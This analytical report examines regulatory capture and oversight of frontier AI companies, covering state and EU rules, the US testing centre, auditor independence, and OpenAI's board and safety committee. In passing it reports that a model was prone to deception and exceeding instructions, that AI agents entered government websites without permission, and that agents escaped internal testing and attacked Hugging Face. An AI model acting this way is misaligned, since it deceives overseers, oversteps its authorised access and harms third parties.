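Technology companies and investors had opposed the original bill, arguing that a patchwork of state laws would burden developers and slow innovation. Some also put money into elections. Birhane and colleagues mention a new super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. In November 2025, while Hochul was still considering the bill, the super PAC announced that it would oppose the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the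 bill's sponsor in the State Assembly.

Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission, so the public can see how much they spent against a candidate. The filings can't show whether the money affected the RAISE Act. The legislature had passed the bill five months before the group named Bores as a target, so the threat could have affected the final text only by making the governor, or legislators who had to agree to the amendments, more cautious.

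Hochul instead said she wanted New York's law to build on one that California had just adopted, so that developers would face a common standard in both states. President Trump also signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, and a law close to California's may have looked easier to defend. Both explanations are plausible, but neither rules out lobbying, because companies were also asking for uniform rules. Dated earlier drafts from the governor's office would show whether the ban on release disappeared before or after companies asked her to remove it.

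The companies did not all want the same thing. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the law Hochul signed, although one of OpenAI's leaders was helping to fund the campaign against the law's sponsor.

### Europe's code of practice and delayed rules

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it with input from companies, civil society groups and others, and the European Commission published the final version in July 2025. Birhane and colleagues say the code became weaker at each stage, until protections for human rights were optional.

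Comparing successive drafts can show that the text changed, but not why. The experts may have had a legal reason to narrow it, because the AI Act links "systemic risk" to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can also discriminate against people. But the Act's definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights, so the experts could have kept those protections mandatory. Companies had argued that drafts of the code went further than the law. Meta refused to sign even the final version for that reason, so the industry did not get everything it wanted.

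The second European dispute was over timing. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, a date *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) still gave in March 2026. In July 2025, executives of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause because they found the rules unclear and overlapping. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, according to *MARLA* (2026), a paper on how regulators learn under the Act.

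This sequence looks like successful lobbying, and Birhane and colleagues say that the Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the Act. Pressure may also have come from abroad. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) states that American advocacy for deregulation influenced the EU's priorities in applying the Act.

The Commission said it postponed the rules because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* also reports that 14 of the 27 member states had not designated any national authority by the relevant deadline. A regulator with no staff and no standards might reasonably have postponed the rules even if no company had asked it to.

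The lateness of the standards doesn't rule out industry influence, though. In early 2024 one expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested that some companies might be deliberately slowing the bodies that write AI standards. If they did, industry influence helped cause the delay that became the official reason for giving the industry what it wanted. One interviewee's suspicion is weak evidence, but it could be checked against the standards bodies' records, which would show who asked for extensions, who missed deadlines and whose objections reopened settled text.

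The delay could be sensible policy or a result of capture, depending on what officials do with the extra time. If they use it to finish the standards and appoint national authorities, the public may get rules that work. Industry influence will become a more convincing explanation for the delay if the standards are still missing as the new deadline approaches and companies ask for another pause.

### Political control of the American testing centre

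The US AI Safety Institute had about a dozen staff, $10 million and a clear mandate to work on the safety of advanced AI when Araujo and colleagues described it in October 2024. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

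The new centre was to be the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It would compare American systems with those of rival countries and look for back doors in foreign AI. It would also represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies". Arguing against foreign rules for American AI would make it embarrassing for the centre to publish evidence from its tests that those rules are needed.

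The centre remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and continued to test AI systems and make voluntary agreements with developers. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* included a comment that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025), however, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. The mandate supports both views because it kept the tests but changed their purpose.

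The turnover of directors in 2026 is more troubling than the change of name. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). By November the centre still had no permanent head, and its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

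The centre had also stopped publishing its research. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed claims from unnamed people that the administration had ordered the centre to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities. Members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August. That month the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

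Secrecy can be justified, since a detailed report on how well a model breaks into computers might help criminals choose their tools. But officials could remove the dangerous details and publish the rest, or give members of Congress a confidential version. Stopping all public reports makes capture harder to detect, because outsiders can no longer compare the centre's conclusions with what they see a model do.

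The White House has also taken a more direct part in running the centre. In the spring of 2026, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. By October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House. A White House official said the move was necessary because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press (carried by ABC News) that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

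Critics in that story feared that officials would alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. It needs the money, since its $10 million a year is about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Neither group had an example of an altered finding. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so at least one large company was not openly trying to weaken it. The evidence for political control is clearer than the evidence for industry control.

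None of the experts interviewed in early 2024 thought that companies were trying to capture regulators by changing how government bodies were organised. Two years later, a reorganisation had brought the country's main public evaluator of AI closer to the president, but the government itself seems to have pushed for the change.

The government can also use a regulator to put pressure on companies. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) gives an example from autumn 2026. Trump threatened AI companies with the government's criminal and regulatory power if they tried to slow development. At the end of September, their leaders signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), present. The next morning, Ferguson revealed that the FTC had been investigating several of the companies for weeks. Days later, Trump appointed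 him to a task force that manages the government's relations with the same companies.

Austin argues that the administration can now approve the kinds of cooperation it likes and threaten to use competition law against the kinds it doesn't, including any agreement to slow down. There is a more ordinary explanation for the FTC's investigation. Protecting consumers is the agency's job, and it had opened the case before anyone signed the accord. Showing political influence would require evidence that the FTC pursued companies that called for a slowdown and went easier on similar companies that did not.

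## Auditors and standards bodies that depend on the companies they check

Private auditors and evaluators do much of the checking of AI companies. They answer less directly to politicians than a public agency does, but they usually need something from the company they check, such as a contract, access to its models or permission to publish.

### How a checker comes to depend on a company

In most audits, the company chooses the auditor. If it has several to choose from, it can pick one known for leniency, which gives auditors a reason to seek that reputation. The company usually also pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose next year's contract. An auditor can afford to lose a client that provides 2% of its income, but probably not one that provides 60%.

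An evaluator that takes no fee from a company may still depend on it for access. The company can punish an unwelcome report by not inviting the evaluator back, without giving a reason. It may also have a contractual right to redact or stop the report, so a serious problem the evaluator finds may never be made public. The evaluator's staff may also hope to work for the company one day, like the American patent examiners who were lenient towards firms that later hired them.

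An auditor can be independent of a company in one respect and dependent on it in another. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI but depends on it for access. A British company's financial auditor takes the company's money but has a legal right to see its books.

### Grades of independence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 rather than yes or no. The paper is mainly about AI agents, but its grades for who controls the auditor apply to almost any audit.

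| Grade | Who does the audit |
|---|---|
| 0 | The people responsible for the system review it themselves |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company pays |
| 3 | An organisation that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access |

Most outside audits of algorithms are at grade 2. The auditors that six AI companies promised the White House will probably be at grade 2 as well, because each company hires its own. Transluce doesn't fit neatly into either grade 2 or grade 3, because it is unpaid but lacks the enforceable right of access that grade 3 requires.

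Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade the evidence and the technology behind an audit. Evidence scores 0 if it is only an AI agent's own account of what it did, 1 if it comes from logs that the agent's provider could alter, and higher if tampering would be detectable. The technology grade matters when the auditor uses AI, and it falls as the auditor's system shares more components with the system it audits. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. An audit that relies on logs the company could alter therefore scores at most 1, even if a regulator appoints and pays the auditor.

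A little probability explains why shared technology matters. Suppose a company's AI system misses 20% of faults and the auditor's AI system also misses 20%. If p is that rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss a fault is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

Suppose a system and its auditor each miss 20% of faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If ρ is 0, 4% of faults escape both. If both run on the same underlying model and ρ is 0.5, 12% escape. If ρ is 1, 20% escape and the auditor adds nothing. Hiring more auditors of the same kind helps less than their number suggests, because n of them are equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. When ρ is 0.5, nine auditors are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no number is equivalent to more than two.

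Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would reveal 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. The figure is an illustration rather than a measurement, because it rests on assumed values, including that systems from the same model family share 90% of their blind spots. The lowest-grade rule is also debatable, since a well-paid independent auditor with poor logs may still notice things that an internal team with the same logs would rather not report. A grade covers only independence, and Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that the result is "well-attested irrelevance" when a badly designed audit earns a high one.

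### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that independence changes what auditors report comes from Gujarat, in western India, where the state required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their air and water pollution and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement, conducted with the regulator's help.

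Their experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old system as a control group. At the other plants, they made several changes at once. They assigned auditors at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, so no plant could withhold the money. Technical staff from independent institutions repeated some of the measurements at a random sample of these plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their figures were closer to the repeat measurements, which is similar to the reward for honest reporting in Tirole's model.

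The old system had produced mostly false reports. In the control group, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the legal limit.

Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as complying when it was not. Auditors who worked in both groups at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants in the reformed system than at the plants that hired them directly, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest people.

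In a later survey, pollution was also modestly lower at plants in the reformed system, by about 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator if an auditor told the truth about them.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, we can't tell from the experiment how much each part contributed. Without repeat measurements, for example, random assignment might have achieved little, since a plant could still have bribed whichever auditor arrived.

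### What would work for AI

Central payment would be the easiest reform to apply to AI. Companies could pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, and a public body or an independent trust could hire the auditors. Random assignment is harder because few organisations can test a frontier model, and a specialist in biological weapons can't simply replace a specialist in hacking. But even a lottery among three qualified teams would stop a company from choosing the most agreeable one. Training more evaluators, including in poorer countries, would make the lottery more useful.

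The repeat checks are the main difficulty in applying this approach to AI. In Gujarat, a second team could put a probe in the same chimney, use the same method and get a number in the same units. When two teams test whether an AI model can break into a computer network, one may succeed where the other fails because it wrote better instructions or gave the model better tools. A gap between their results might mean that the first auditor was lenient, or only that it was less skilled. An auditor whose pay depended on matching the second team's result would also have a reason to choose the most predictable test over the most thorough one. Test results also become less informative once companies have to pass the tests.

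Parts of an AI audit can be repeated, though. A second team could check whether the company ran the tests it reported, whether a safeguard was on when the company said it was, and whether a stored copy of the model gives the same results under the same settings. These checks would catch false reporting, which was the problem in Gujarat, but not an honest auditor's mistake in choosing which test to run.

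The researchers in Gujarat could spot an auditor whose readings were consistently too low because there were hundreds of plants and repeated visits. With half a dozen large AI companies and perhaps one full audit a year at each, it could take many years to tell whether an auditor was lenient or had missed problems by chance. Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that could penalise or close a plant. A truthful report on an AI company may have much less effect if it goes only to the company.

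### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies assess how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Since the 1970s, the largest agencies have earned most of their fees from the organisations that issue the debt, not from the investors who rely on the ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that wanted to sell a bundle of mortgages could ask several agencies for a preliminary rating and hire the one that offered the highest.

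The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, reported in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The commission called the rating agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". It blamed pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, but also the agencies' flawed computer models, their pursuit of market share, their thin staffing and the lack of public oversight. An agency paid by someone else but using the same faulty model of house prices would have made many of the same mistakes.

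In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to rate new securities, a reform similar to the one in Gujarat. The final law only required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, to study the idea, and issuers still choose which agencies rate their securities.

### Boeing's own certifiers

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers approve designs on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees had the access that outside AI evaluators often lack, but Boeing paid their salaries and managed their careers.

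Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. Investigators for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded in September 2020 that the FAA had failed in its oversight of Boeing. They found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the investigators found no sign that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 survey of these employees, 39% of those who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

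In January 2020, a separate expert committee set up by the Transportation Secretary had called the certification system effective. It thought delegation should stay because the FAA could not do all the work itself. This view is compatible with the harsher findings if the fault lay in how Boeing and the FAA ran the system. Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more say over which company employees could act for it.

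The Boeing case is a reason not to treat an AI evaluator's access to a company as a substitute for independence from it. An evaluator who works inside a company but is employed by someone else is in a better position than Boeing's certifiers were, provided the evaluator can report to that employer without the company's permission.

### Who audits AI companies now

The September 2026 accord between the White House and six AI companies includes an "independent external auditor" to assess whether each company's internal controls work, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A committee of the company's own board then evaluates the auditor's reports. The statement that later set the deadlines, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, left out the word "independent", though this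 may just be shorthand. Stan reports that companies must hire their auditors by 31 December but have until 31 January to adopt minimum standards for the controls. An auditor could therefore start work before the company has decided what it will be audited against.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes stricter rules. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and work on standard terms, so that companies could not shop around for favourable ones. People moving between auditing and industry would have to wait before starting the new job. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on their clients. Several of its contributors work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain business if auditing grew, though the rules would bind them too.

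The paper also defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to private information and an examination of the company as a whole. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and as of January 2026 neither of the top two levels was technically or organisationally feasible. Readers therefore need to know which level an audit reached to judge what it means that a company "passed".

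AEF-1, a voluntary standard from a group of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. If all evaluators insist on the same conditions, a company can't easily get weaker ones by switching evaluators. But an evaluator that refuses poor terms may lose access, and the company can invite someone less demanding. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that companies usually grant private access through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and that companies can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment.

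Two bills in the US Congress, the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, would give outside checkers a firmer legal footing. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), both rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that would test models within a system run by a new federal regulator. The government could then block a dangerous model. This could bring in more expertise than one agency can hire. But if companies could choose their own tester, they could look for the most lenient one, as banks did with rating agencies. To prevent this, the regulator would have to assign the testers itself or remove the lenient ones.

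The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would not depend on the companies for their pay, but they could face the kind of political pressure that CAISI, the American testing centre, has already faced. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem.

For now, companies largely control access to their models even when the government does the testing. Under a deal described in MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review*, those companies would let CAISI examine new models before release. The White House did not publish its framework for these voluntary reviews, so outsiders can't judge how independent the reviews are. Companies outside the briefings could also struggle to decide whether to take part, according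 to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), policy advocates asked President Trump to publish the framework.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that would set rules for AI companies and decide who is qualified to audit them. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the companies intended to do this without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

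The idea came from Demis Hassabis's proposal in July for a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry runs or funds to set and enforce rules for its own members. It writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel them.

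The three companies originally wanted federal supervision. In July the administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with help from industry (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). The plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026).

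*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李, gives a fuller account of The Information's reporting. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also opposed the draft order, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. Lobbying may therefore have helped remove the public supervisor from the plan, but the companies that lobbied against it were not the ones that now intend to regulate themselves.

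The new body would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, turn the companies' voluntary promises into specific practices, and certify auditors. Its organisers have not decided whether it should also test models itself. Some doubt that CAISI has the resources to do all the necessary testing, and want to supplement CAISI's work. Stan notes that the body's enforcement powers are still undefined.

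Expertise is a good argument for the plan. The companies' staff know how their models fail and which tests are easy to pass, and CAISI can't afford many people like them. According to 李, the candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit and advises CAISI. Few people understand the testing of AI models better, but METR might need the new body's certificate, and OpenAI would have to follow its rules. These conflicts may never arise, because the organisers had not yet approached everyone on the list of possible leaders, but other candidates with the same expertise would often have similar ties.

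The other argument is that three companies can agree within months on a common form for reporting incidents, while the bills in Congress may not pass at all. A modest shared standard in early 2027 could do more good than a strict law in 2029, if the companies follow it.

It is doubtful that AI companies would follow the Standards Authority's rulings without a public supervisor. In the brokerage industry, the SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties, and a firm that deals with the public generally has to be a FINRA member. By contrast, an AI company that disliked a ruling could leave the Standards Authority and keep releasing models. The Authority's founders would also presumably provide much of its money and staff, so the auditors it certifies might be no more independent than it is. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*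 (Steele, 2026) argues from the history of finance that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a middle course in which a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could accredit auditing firms and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, but the government would have the final say over its standards. The proposal is modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. The Standards Authority could take on this role later if Congress gave it a supervisor, but its founders would already have written the first rules by then.

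Some people in the industry fear that developers of open models, which anyone can download, will have little say in rules that later apply to them. The body would decide which models are advanced enough to need assessment. 李 reports that Meta and many open-model developers would probably fall outside the first round, but could come under the standards once their models were capable enough. A voluntary standard can't keep a rival out of the market by itself, but it could if government departments or large customers bought only from certified companies, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends building audit requirements into public procurement. A requirement that Google could easily afford but that would ruin a small developer would then favour established firms, much as a costly licence does.

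By early December 2026, the three companies had not announced a launch. If they keep to their timetable, the six signatories of the White House accord may hire their auditors before the body opens and can certify them.

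## Safety committees and boards inside AI companies

An auditor's report only has an effect if someone acts on it, and inside an AI company that is usually the chief executive, the board or a board committee. They can stop a release faster than any regulator can, but they are also the most exposed to pressure from staff, investors and launch schedules to go ahead.

### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole attributed the gap between formal and real authority to differences in information in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). A superior who has the right to decide but knows little will usually approve what a better-informed subordinate recommends.

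In their model, a principal and an agent each try to find out which of several projects is best. Suppose the principal is a nine-member board and the agent is the company's management. Let E be the chance that the board learns enough to judge a release for itself, and let e be the chance that the managers do. If the board is informed, it imposes its own choice. If only the managers are informed, the board accepts their recommendation, because it expects their aims to overlap with its own and a blind choice could be disastrous. The managers therefore have real authority with probability

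(1 − E)e.

If E is 0.1 and e is 0.9, the managers in effect decide 81% of the time, even though the board has full legal authority. If the board raised E to 0.6 by hiring its own experts, that figure would fall to 36%.

That assumes the managers keep investigating as hard as before, but in the model they investigate less, because they gain less from being informed when the board often overrules them. If e fell to 0.5, the chance that neither side understood the release would be 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, compared with 9% at the start. Aghion and Tirole concluded that a principal can sometimes do better by staying too busy to interfere. Their conclusion is less persuasive for AI safety, since a board can order managers to run particular tests, including ones whose results the managers would rather not see.

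The model also assumes that people will obey an informed board's decisions. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff refused to accept a decision by its board.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

At the time, the six-member board of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, including its commercial arm. Three members worked at the company: Sam Altman, its chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. A majority of the board could dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat.

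On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. In a public statement, they said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Microsoft found out only shortly before the public did. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned that day, and three senior researchers followed.

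On Saturday, OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with wrongdoing, the company's finances or its safety practices. Investors pressed the board to bring Altman back. Employees had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt.

Altman went to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. That night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Shortly before midnight in California, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft.

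On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to join them there unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for all of them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined. Altman did not regain his board seat at first, and he agreed to an investigation into the events.

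Neither Microsoft nor the employees had a vote, but together they had more real power than the board. Microsoft's offer gave the employees a single place to go, when otherwise they would have been threatening to leave for uncertain jobs at many different companies. If the employees had not been willing to follow, Microsoft would have hired only two executives and left OpenAI largely intact. The board could probably have survived losing a tenth of the staff, but it could not have run the company after losing nearly all of them.

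The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's removal, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require it to remove him. It also found that the directors had moved quickly, had not warned important stakeholders and had not expected to destabilise the company. The new board commissioned the review, and outsiders could read only the summary.

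In a 2024 podcast, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor responded by citing the review's conclusion. Both could be right about the facts. The directors may have had no particular safety complaint but still felt unable to oversee safety because they could not rely on what the chief executive told them.

A board that stopped a dangerous release might fare better than OpenAI's board did when it dismissed a popular chief executive in 2023. Employees would have to wait for one product rather than accept a new leader. A board with alarming test results could also explain its decision, which the 2023 board barely tried to do. But a long delay could threaten the value of employees' shares, as the dismissal did.

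### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. A year later, OpenAI restructured its commercial operations as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose the restructuring on conditions set out in an October 2025 memorandum.

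Management decides on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, but the committee can halt a release even if it falls within the company's risk thresholds. This power matters because the company writes the thresholds and can change them.

The committee therefore has strong formal authority, but its real authority depends largely on how likely it is to learn enough to disagree. If its part-time members rely on the Safety Advisory Group for their information, they will usually see a release as management sees it. The memorandum helps somewhat by letting Kolter attend the commercial company's board meetings and see the safety information that board receives.

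The foundation can also appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, which is its strongest power. But Stokel-Walker reports that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. To use this power against that board, the foundation would need some of them to vote against themselves or close colleagues. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit might mainly have handed out grants. But she worried about the shared directors because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

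OpenAI has taken some steps to limit this conflict. Kolter sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who became a foundation director in September 2026, attends the commercial board as an observer without a vote. The memorandum also requires the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. This rule is hard to enforce because a director who fears losing revenue can sincerely describe a risk as small.

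Directors who sit on both boards know the company's plans. If the boards shared no directors, the foundation's board might hear about a release only when management chose to mention it. Observers such as Kolter and Christiano are a reasonable compromise, since they can listen without having to vote as company directors. They still need enough allies on the foundation's board or the committee to act on what they hear.

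In a press release from the Economic Security Project, Teri Olle, a member of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, called on Bonta to go further and revisit the agreement to protect the public interest and the nonprofit's charitable assets.

Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until it had reduced certain risks. He declined to say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Confidentiality may encourage frank discussion, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the committee has stopped several bad releases or approved everything.

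### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task.

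OpenAI delayed its latest model after its own researchers raised security concerns, Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The delay had drawbacks for OpenAI, which announced it the day before its annual conference for software developers. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Researchers with no formal power to block a launch therefore seem to have persuaded the people who had that power.

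OpenAI's managers probably ordered the halt, since they normally make such decisions and the public explanation came from Jain, who is one of them. Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral". Neither account credits the Safety and Security Committee, and no public evidence shows that it ordered the halt. The committee may still have influenced the decision, because managers who expect a committee to refuse a model have reason to withdraw it first. Dated records of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, management's decision and any message from the committee would show which came first.

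OpenAI had other reasons to hold the model back. A model that ignores its instructions may sell badly. OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. Its president was due at the White House the day after the announcement, when technology companies were under new pressure to answer for misuse of their models.

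Jackson doubts that the announcement was a publicity stunt meant to make the technology look powerful, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

OpenAI gave up less than "scrapping" suggests, because it planned to keep the underlying model and build later versions of GPT-6 on it while working on the failures. It lost a launch date and perhaps some customers, but not the whole investment. Managers may be much less willing to listen to researchers who say the underlying model should never be used.

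Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but that it shouldn't have been left to a private company. A competitor might exploit the delay, and companies that have fallen behind have even more reason to release a risky model. A company committee can't solve this problem even if it works perfectly, because it can stop only its own company's releases.

### California sues the company and its overseer

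Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI's commercial company and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that is supposed to oversee it, on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. About a year earlier, he had made the foundation's oversight a condition of OpenAI's restructuring.

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight." He claims that the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. He blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI has not yet had to answer these allegations at trial.

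The complaint's opening allegations use "OpenAI" for both the foundation and the company, so they do not specify whether the foundation's directors knew of the warnings. If the directors knew and did nothing, more information would not have helped. If they did not know, the committee's power to halt a release was useless. That power may have been of little use anyway, because the agents escaped during internal testing, before any release. The committee's power to require safety measures seems better suited to preventing such an escape.

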